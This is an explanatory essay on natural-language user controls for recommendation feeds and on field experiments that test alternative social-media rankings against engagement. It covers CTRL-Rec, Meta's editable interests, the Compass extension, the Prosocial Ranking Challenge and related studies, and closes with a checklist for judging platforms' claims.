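Nineteen sliders can't express a wish such as "no politics after eight in the evening" or "funny, but not mean". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type such requests and add a term for them to the usual weighted sum:

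score(u, i, r) = usual score(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here v(u, i, r) estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given the request r, and w sets how much the request counts. The first part of the formula still reflects past behaviour, which matters because users don't write down everything they like.

The obvious way to calculate v is to ask a language model about every item, but a large platform has billions of items. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a faster substitute on the language model's answers, a technique called distillation. They had one language model invent requests that film viewers might make, and another rate how well randomly chosen films met them, which produced 220,000 examples. They then trained two smaller models. One turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, f(u, r), and the other does the same for a film, g(i). The training adjusts both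 until

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The service can calculate g for every film in advance. When someone types a request, it needs to run one model once and then do some simple arithmetic. This is fast enough to use when the service gathers candidates, so a request can bring in films that the ordinary system would never have scored. "Movies with inclement weather" produced *The Perfect Storm* and *The Day After Tomorrow*. A request for a green ogre produced two Shrek films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*.

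The weight w largely determines whether the request has any visible effect. Suppose the viewer of the five videos types "teach me something and don't upset me", and the usual score is predicted engagement. The match values are invented.

| Video | Engagement | Match to request | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the quarrel | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B, the favourite | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
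| C, the explainer | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.35 |
| D, the dull clip | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| E, the accident | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

At a weight of 0.2, the screen shows the quarrel, the favourite and the accident, the same three videos as before the request. At a weight of 1, the explainer comes first, but the quarrel is still third.

Carroll and colleagues recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, to find out whether people liked being able to make such requests. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus a box for requests. The first four measures below are ratings out of 7.

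| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested." One participant liked being able to ask for a "vibe" that didn't belong to any genre, and another asked for films that he and his partner could both enjoy.

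The results are encouraging but come from an easy test. Letterboxd users care about films and can describe what they like. Genre and decade filters are a weak comparison, and "engagement" here meant pressing a button, so we don't know whether people would have watched the films. Nineteen people are also too few to establish that engagement would be unaffected.

The study also gave requests nearly all the weight, so it didn't really test a balance between requests and past behaviour. The method combined each film's rank on the two measures, with a weight of 0.995 on the request. If the other weight was 0.005, moving up one place in the request ranking counted as much as moving up 199 places in the engagement ranking. That is close to a search engine that leans slightly towards the user's tastes. A social media feed would presumably give a request much less weight, and we don't know how people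 would feel about it then.

### Interests that people can read and correct

Users may not know what to ask for until they see what the system has inferred about them. Recommenders store these inferences as lists of numbers that people can't interpret. In a statement on the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram explains that language models can now name clusters of similar posts, turning a set of coordinates into a label such as "men's fashion". Instagram's Your Algorithm page shows users a list of these names and lets them edit it.

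*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system that Meta built for this page. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests. The system keeps only the interests supported by at least three past actions, and displays some of them. When the user adds or removes an interest, the system stores that choice separately from its own guesses and gives it priority until the user changes it. This prevents later clicks from gradually undoing what the user asked for, as happens with buttons.

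When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5 per cent accurate. They most often rejected an interest because they had viewed such content without being interested in it (41 per cent of rejections). Another 29 per cent concerned passing interests. A system that learns from behaviour will keep making both mistakes unless somebody corrects it.

The page shows only part of what the system uses, however, so people can correct only the wrong guesses it lists. The rule requiring three supporting actions also leaves out many real interests. In a separate test, it raised the accuracy of the retained interests from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent but reduced the share of known interests that the system found from 46.2 to 28.7 per cent.

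When a user adds an interest, the system searches for candidate videos on the subject, adds a temporary bonus to their scores and can reserve a few places near the top of the feed for them. Users who watched more than ten videos after adding interests received, on average, a matching video that same day for 79.6 per cent of those interests. To see which steps mattered, Guo and colleagues switched them off one after another for random groups of users.

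| Step removed | Fall in interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Bonus in the ranking score | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Search for matching candidates | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

The bonus in the ranking score accounts for only about a quarter of the total effect. A platform that added a request term to its score and changed nothing else would therefore disappoint many people. (The exact shares depend on the order in which the researchers removed the steps.)

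The system also limits how much of a new interest people see. It counts how often each interest has recently appeared and reduces the boost as the count rises, so that someone who adds "painting" still sees other things. By updating this count in real time and recalibrating the limit, Meta reduced the number of days on which one interest flooded the feed by 15.4 per cent. The limit is sensible, but Meta, rather than the user, sets it.

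People had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55 per cent of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations. But the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher for the matching videos, and they spent 10 per cent less time on each. Perhaps they valued these videos but didn't find them gripping, like the documentaries that Netflix subscribers once gave five stars. Or the system may have chosen worse videos for interests it had little data on. In either case, a team that judged the feature by watch time could easily decide to give declared interests less weight.

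Removing an interest does not always keep it out of a user's recommendations. Guo and colleagues tested a stronger method, which also lowers the scores of ordinary recommendations that resemble the unwanted interest. Compared with Meta's existing filter, it reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8 per cent on the same day and by 24.0 per cent after four weeks. If half of the removed interests had reappeared on the first day under the existing filter, about 44 per cent would still reappear under the new method. The paper reports only the relative improvement, so people outside Meta cannot tell how often users still see things they have asked not to see.

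### Reminders while scrolling

People forget about settings pages. People absorbed in a feed seldom stop to think about what is wrong with it, and by the time they close the app, the opportunity has passed. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks users for their preferences inside YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos.

A user names something they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". When it is unclear whether a video fits the description, the extension prompts the user. If the user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding video games to the list of things to avoid. It also shows occasional summaries of what the user has been watching.

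The extension can't change YouTube's ranking score, so it changes the feed in other ways. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos over two days match something the user wants, the extension searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them there. YouTube's system counts this as real engagement and raises its predictions for similar videos. If that fails, the extension inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also hides videos that match something the user wants to avoid.

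Fifteen people tried it over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had one that kept the settings page but left out the prompts, the continuing adjustments and the inserted videos.

| Average per person | With prompts | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
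| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Sense of control over the feed (out of 7) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The figure of 0.14 means one person out of seven changed a preference once. Another forgot the tool existed and called it "out of sight, out of mind". The group with prompts made 73 of its 92 refinements in the feed rather than on the settings page. Their feeds were about as varied as the other group's, and they found the tool no harder to use.

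Prompts probably explain most of the difference in refinements, but they explain less of the difference in matching videos, because the full version also ran background searches nearly four times as often and inserted 107 videos. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these features on a small group of mostly young volunteers from a university. People with prompts also rated their time as better spent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

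The extension made no significant difference to how much unwanted content people saw. Participants wanted to avoid content such as violent, low-quality or AI-made videos, which are harder to recognise from a title and a few still images than football is. Both versions also hid matching videos, so there was less room for a difference.

### What the large platforms let people ask for

Several platforms introduced controls of this kind in 2025 and 2026. *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026) describes those on Threads, Instagram and TikTok. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Facebook's, which the company announced on 13 October.

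| Service | Control | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | Your Algo (June 2026) | Ask privately for more or less of something, for one, three or seven days |
| Instagram | Your Algorithm (December 2025, extended in June 2026) | See the interests the system has inferred, and ask for more or less of a subject |
| Facebook | Your Algorithm (updated October 2026) | Add or remove topics, type a request, and answer follow-up questions |
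| TikTok | Manage Topics (2024, extended in 2025) | Move sliders for set topics, and filter out a keyword and its synonyms |

A forerunner on Threads in February 2026 required people to publish their request as a post beginning "Dear Algo". Few people would want to announce that they need a rest from news about cancer, so making requests private was a clear improvement. An expiry date suits a temporary wish like that, or an interest in a tournament that ends on Sunday. It doesn't suit someone recovering from an eating disorder, who would have to ask again every week to avoid content they never want to see.

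Facebook's follow-up questions deal with a weakness of buttons, which don't record why a user pressed them. Someone who presses "not interested" on a video of a crying politician may dislike the politician, the crying or politics in general. Facebook may now ask which, and says that recommendations will "update in real time" once the person answers in their own words.

All these controls handle topics, and there is good evidence from Instagram that asking for a topic works. In an independent check by another AI model, 87.2 per cent of the videos shown for a declared interest were about it. It is much less clear what happens when a user asks for "more that teaches me" or "less of what upsets me".

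Threads appears to accept something like the second, since Ammon News gives "less stressful news" as an example. But accepting a request doesn't guarantee that the feed will meet it. Meta's system converts what people type on Instagram into a named interest and looks for videos on that subject. "More that teaches me" could easily become "education", which would bring videos about schools. Guo and colleagues tested whether videos were on topic and whether people liked and watched them, but not whether anyone learned more or felt less upset.

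The research systems come closer, because values such as "caring" aren't topics and Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec to handle requests about tone. But CTRL-Rec uses a language model to score whether an item fits the words of a request. A fluent explainer full of mistakes would fit "teach me something" very well. The model may also be unable to predict that a cheerful video about newborn babies would upset a particular viewer unless the viewer explains why.

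Some wishes concern the whole feed or session rather than single items. A person who wants to stop after half an hour, for example, needs a limit on the session. Carroll and colleagues leave out requests about the mix, such as half of one thing and half of another. Barua and colleagues found that people mostly asked for particular topics and seldom mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use, perhaps because the prompts appeared next to individual videos.

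Platforms also refuse some requests. *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026) says that Meta wants to know what people would like to see instead, "within reason". Meta's system applies the same safety rules to interests that people type as to those it infers, and shows an error message when it rejects one. It should reject a request for videos promoting anorexia, but safety limits tend to produce false alarms, and the filter might also reject "recovering from anorexia".

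### Whether controls can carry much of the load

A control that only a few people use can't do much about a bad default. Barua and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely find settings pages, and that only a small fraction of users build their own feed on the services that allow it. None of the 2026 announcements of the new tools includes usage figures. Plain language and follow-up questions should get more people to use them, but probably not a majority.

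A control that few people use can still matter a great deal to some of them, such as a bereaved parent who wants to remove baby videos. A platform could also use these edits to infer what other people with similar histories might remove if they thought of it. The edits wouldn't come from a random sample, so they would need the same corrections as survey answers. Low use is also weak evidence of low demand while the controls are hard to find and appear to do nothing, because people may have understandably given up on them.

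Controls are harder to defend as a substitute for a good objective, because each slider or prompt shifts some of the platform's work to users. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study, some participants with all nineteen sliders complained of too many options, while others with only a few complained that they couldn't adjust everything they cared about. The people who most need to change their feed may also be least able to, because they are tired, unhappy or absorbed in it. Controls are best for differences in taste that no platform could guess, but they are a poor way to deal with harms that a platform could prevent for everyone.

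Barua and colleagues suggest that a parent could use their method to steer a child's feed. That may be reasonable for a seven-year-old, but a fifteen-year-old who is secretly wondering whether they are gay could lose something important if a parent set the feed to avoid the subject. The parent would then be setting an objective that is meant to serve the child's wishes. Compass was tested by young adults, so the results don't show how younger people would respond.

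People may also ask for things they turn out not to want. In the film study by Dokoupil and colleagues, participants set sliders for more variety and then preferred the less varied films. The shorter viewing times on Instagram might be another case. But the system shouldn't overrule a request as soon as behaviour contradicts it, since people may have made the request to help them resist that behaviour. It seems better to show people what their request has done and ask whether they still want it. Compass does this with its summaries, and people became less likely to reject its prompts as the study went on.

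One-sided feeds are more worrying in politics than in hobbies. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, people saw fewer posts from the other political side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value, for instance by keeping it within some range of what other people see. They also suggest looking for posts that express opposing values but are appreciated by people on both sides.

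A limit like that makes sense for viewpoints, although it takes back some of the control the slider offered. It would be wrong to apply it to content that distresses people. Someone who never wants to see a car crash again isn't closing their mind, so YouTube's argument about echo chambers doesn't justify showing them more. A platform could let people mute whole subjects that upset them and still ensure that a request for less politics doesn't remove only one party's content.

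In every system that a platform runs, the platform decides how much a user's request counts against predicted engagement, how soon the boost fades and how many places to reserve. It can later weaken the effect of requests without removing anything from the settings page. Ammon News describes customisation as a way for platforms to boost engagement, but the two conflict when a request lowers watch time, as "less of what keeps me up at night" should. European regulators have told TikTok to give users' explicit preferences more weight, but an outsider can't check such a change without knowing the old weight and the new one.

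Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could easily let users set the weight on their requests too. The viewer who asked to learn something could then raise the weight from 0.2 to 1, which would move the explainer to the top. If the quarrel in third place still bothered them, they could raise the weight further, but the dull clip would replace the quarrel only above 3.25.

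## Testing whether a revised objective serves users better

A viewer who raises the weight on a request can look at the new screen and decide whether it is better, but a platform that changes the objective for millions of people needs more than first impressions. An experiment in which some people get the new ranking and others keep the old one is a better test than an audit such as the one by Milli and colleagues. The audit records how people react to a feed on one day, and a ranking may take months to change what people know, how they feel and what they come back for.

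### What a fair test needs

Suppose the video service stops ranking by engagement alone and adopts the mixed score with a safety limit. It now shows the explainer, the favourite and the dull clip instead of the quarrel, the accident and the favourite. Before the test starts, the team should write down a measure for each goal. It might count how many viewers still call a video worth the time a week later, how many take up a subject that was new to them, how many pass a short quiz and how many report something distressing. If the team instead looks through twenty unrelated measures after the results are in, it will on average find one "significant" effect at the 5% level even if the new ranking does nothing.

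Each goal needs its own measure because a ranking can change one outcome without changing a closely related one. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed made people's political opinions more conservative. But Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the feed didn't change how people felt about the other party.

At least one measure in the test should be something the ranking score doesn't include or predict. If the score already predicts who will answer "worth the time", a rise in that answer is weak evidence that viewers are better off. Meta's interest survey was weak evidence for the same reason.

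The service should also assign the new ranking at random, since people who choose a calmer feed may already be calmer. It also has to know what the comparison group saw. After the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed to slow misinformation about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* reports that Guess and colleagues didn't account for these changes in their experiment comparing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, so the ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than the one Facebook normally ran.

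Finally, Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust their habits to a new ranking.

### Why two weeks of clicks can mislead

In this invented example, a new ranking immediately cuts clicks per visit by 4 per cent. People like their visits better and come back more often, so the number of visits rises by half a percentage point each week for twelve weeks and then stays level. The table compares the new ranking with the old one.

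| Week | Visits | Clicks per visit | Total clicks that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1% | −4% | −3.0% |
| 8 | +4% | −4% | −0.2% |
| 12 | +6% | −4% | +1.8% |
| 18 | +6% | −4% | +1.8% |

This change would fail a two-week test. The new ranking starts getting more clicks than the old one in week nine, and by the end of week 18 it has made up all the clicks it lost. YouTube saw much the same pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos.

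Some good changes would fail even a longer test, though. On the old screen of three videos, the viewer engages with 2.25 of them on average, and on the new screen with only 1.30. The average chance that a video is worth the viewer's time rises from 0.38 to 0.53, but viewers would have to visit 73 per cent more often to bring total engagement back to its old level, which they almost certainly won't do. A test that counts clicks would reject this ranking whether it ran for two weeks or two years, so the team needs a different measure as well as a longer test.

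### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a competition for rankings that might improve relations between people who disagree, then tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that either applied one of the five new rankings to their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or kept the platforms' own. The control group's pages had the same delay, so slower loading couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

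Uprank Bridging reorders posts and comments by the average of six qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, which Google software estimates from the text. The team dropped a seventh quality, nuance, because the software mostly picked out long comments. A second version, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracts points for insults, threats and moral outrage. Both scores are weighted sums and carry the usual risks of that method. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that don't fit the usual picture of either party, such as a conservative defending abortion rights. Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value. Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

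The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards the other side's. The researchers measured it with surveys, and none of the rankings used the answers as a target. The table gives polarisation and reported experience in standard deviations, and time in minutes a day on a computer. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

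| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
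| **All five together** | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but the effect is small. People rated their own party's supporters about 40 points higher than the other party's on a 100-point scale, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 points. This change is not quite statistically significant on its own, but there is a significant change in the table's index, which also covers willingness to have friends in each party. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side, though not everyone would call the second change an improvement.

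Time spent per day fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Because people used each site for only a few minutes a day on a computer, these are changes of roughly 7, 11 and 11 per cent. Total time on the three sites fell by about 2 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The combined time figures are almost identical to those the paper gives for the two Uprank rankings alone, and the five separate estimates for X average only 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the other three rankings started about a month later, and the statistical model compares people only with others at the same stage of the experiment on the same date. If so, the headline rise on X reflects only the two Uprank rankings.

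Reported experience got worse in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The experience index asks people whether, in the past two weeks, they made a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful there, saw something that affected them badly or saw something bad for the world. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may simply be depressing, and acknowledges that the organisers never tried the rankings out on users first. The two rankings that did worst both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also added such posts and hardly affected experience.

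The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or news knowledge. The result for news knowledge is disappointing because the designers of Add News built it to inform people. To test knowledge, the researchers showed participants five recent headlines, some of them altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. Five headlines are a crude test, but the Add News group scored, if anything, slightly below the control group.

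Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey, three to four months after their feeds changed. People with new rankings completed the later surveys at about the same rate as the control group, so the dropout probably didn't distort the comparison much.

### Two shorter experiments

In the same election year, two other teams tested rankings on real feeds.

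| | Stray and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Northwestern team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Facebook, X, Reddit | X | Bluesky |
| Method | Desktop extension | Desktop extension | Custom feeds on the site |
| People | 9,386 | 1,256 | 2,000 |
| Time with new feed before last survey | 3 to 4 months | 7 days | 8 weeks |

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation. Posts with at least four signs made up about a tenth of people's feeds. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for half of one group of 727 people and added more of them for half of another group of 529. The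 other half of each group kept their ordinary feeds.

After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100, but not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

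The effect is larger than the Challenge's, even though it was measured after a much shorter time. One plausible reason is greater exposure. These participants agreed to use X daily in a browser and averaged 44 minutes a day there, compared with about three minutes for people in the Challenge.

The Northwestern team could change the ranking itself, without an extension, because open networks such as Bluesky let outsiders build working feeds without permission (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026, *Open Platform Field Experiments*). The team assigned people to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less weight to accounts that post a great deal. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before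 the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election people said they enjoyed Bluesky more with it.

The two university accounts differ on how that feed worked. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says the ranking made no judgement about content, but the university's news release says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If the release is right, the fall in toxicity shows mainly that the ranking worked as designed. The higher enjoyment is better evidence that users benefited, because enjoyment wasn't in the score. Neither account says how much enjoyment rose.

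### The price in engagement

None of these rankings drove large numbers of people away, which is useful to know when companies claim that people will only use feeds ranked for engagement. But the experiments don't rule out a smaller drop in use. In Piccardi and colleagues' early report, people with less hostile feeds spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in their control group, a difference that could have been chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that they did spend less time and give fewer likes. A 10 per cent fall in time would matter a great deal to a platform, and an experiment of this size can easily miss one. People who saw more hostile posts also spent slightly less time than their control group.

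Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto front of what is good for business and what is good for society, since time on X rose while polarisation fell. That seems right for those two goals, but if users' reported experience counts as a third, most of the new rankings improved one goal and worsened another. The best candidate for an improvement is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation, raised time on X and had no clear effect on experience, though it reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day.

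More time on X isn't evidence that people were better off, either, since the feed may just have become harder to leave.

### What the experiments leave open

The two extensions worked only on computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Someone in the Challenge could see a rearranged feed for three minutes on a computer and the ordinary one for an hour on a phone, so a platform-wide change could have a larger effect than the extensions did. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, adds that the effects of the ten-day experiment might fade or build up over time.

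A few thousand volunteers also could not change what creators make. The Challenge's organisers expect journalists and politicians to write more constructively once a ranking rewards it. They might, but creators respond to how the software scores their work as well as to what the score is meant to encourage. A ranking that rewarded the discarded "nuance" score would probably have produced very long comments.

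All three experiments took place in the United States around a bitter election, and their aims were mainly social. Someone may want less partisan hostility for the country's sake without caring whether their own feed helps. The experiments provide very little evidence on whether a new objective can give people more of the novelty or insight they want for themselves. The closest measure in the Challenge is the question about learning something useful, which the paper reports only as part of the combined index. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a more direct test, in which an "intelligence" ranking made people's factual judgements more accurate than an engagement ranking or a random order did. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) says that Piccardi's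 team is now looking at feeds meant to improve mental health.

A test of personal goals would have to first ask each person what they want. It could then assign half of them to a ranking that uses their answers and, three months later, ask everyone how well the feed had given them what they asked for. People who wanted novelty could also list any new subjects they had taken up, and people who wanted to understand something could take a quiz on it. Averages across all participants would hide the result, because helping one person learn Italian and giving another a break from the news are different kinds of success.

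### Reading a small effect

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues also describe the 1.5-point change as equal to two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second sounds far more impressive. The average doesn't show whether everybody changed by 1.5 points or one person in ten changed by 15.

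The margin of error matters more than usual with effects this small. The Challenge's data are consistent with a fall in polarisation of between almost nothing and about 0.05 standard deviations. The team had also planned ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the fall in reported experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation would not.

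A finding of "no effect" needs the same scrutiny. The estimate for well-being was close to zero, but the data are also consistent with a change of up to about 0.04 in either direction, which is larger than the measured fall in polarisation. The uncertainty for news knowledge is more than twice as wide. The experiment can rule out only large effects on either outcome.

Small effects can still be worth having because a platform can apply a ranking to everyone for years at little extra cost. Conversations and videos designed to reduce polarisation have larger effects, but these tend to wear off. The same argument applies to harms, so a company that considers a tiny benefit important because it has a billion users should also take a tiny rise in bad experiences seriously.

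### When the survey becomes the target

Once a platform ranks by predicted survey answers, those answers become a worse measure of whether users are better off, partly because picking the highest prediction favors overestimates. Suppose ten videos each have a 0.50 chance of being worth the time, but a model's predictions for them range from 0.40 to 0.60. If the platform always shows the video with the highest prediction, the predicted rate will be 0.60 but the actual rate will be 0.50. The platform therefore has to collect new survey answers to evaluate the ranking, since the model's own predictions would overstate how well it works.

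New survey answers can also mislead. The model will learn whatever makes people choose "worth the time", including a confident tone or an uplifting last line, and creators will learn it soon afterwards. Something similar happened with Facebook's points for meaningful interaction. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about the other political side attracted especially many comments and reactions.

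When a platform trains its ranking on survey answers, the ranking can start to raise survey scores without serving users better. The platform can slow this by keeping one question out of the training data, asking it of a random sample of users and occasionally changing the wording. If the answers used for training keep improving while answers to the reserved question level off, the problem has probably begun.

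### A checklist for a platform's claims

When a company says that its new objective is better for users, these questions are worth asking:

- Did the company choose its measures before the test, and has it reported all of them, including any that got worse?
- Does at least one measure come from outside the ranking score?
- Did it assign people to the new ranking at random, and did the old ranking stay the same throughout?
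- Did similar numbers of people drop out of each group?
- Did the test run for at least three months, and do the results describe the end of it?
- How large is the change in units that a user would recognise, and how large is the margin of error?
- Which users did worse, and did people get more of what they themselves had asked for?
- Can outsiders check the result? Piccardi's team published its data and code as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), but Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms seldom disclose their own experiments in a form that anyone else could repeat.
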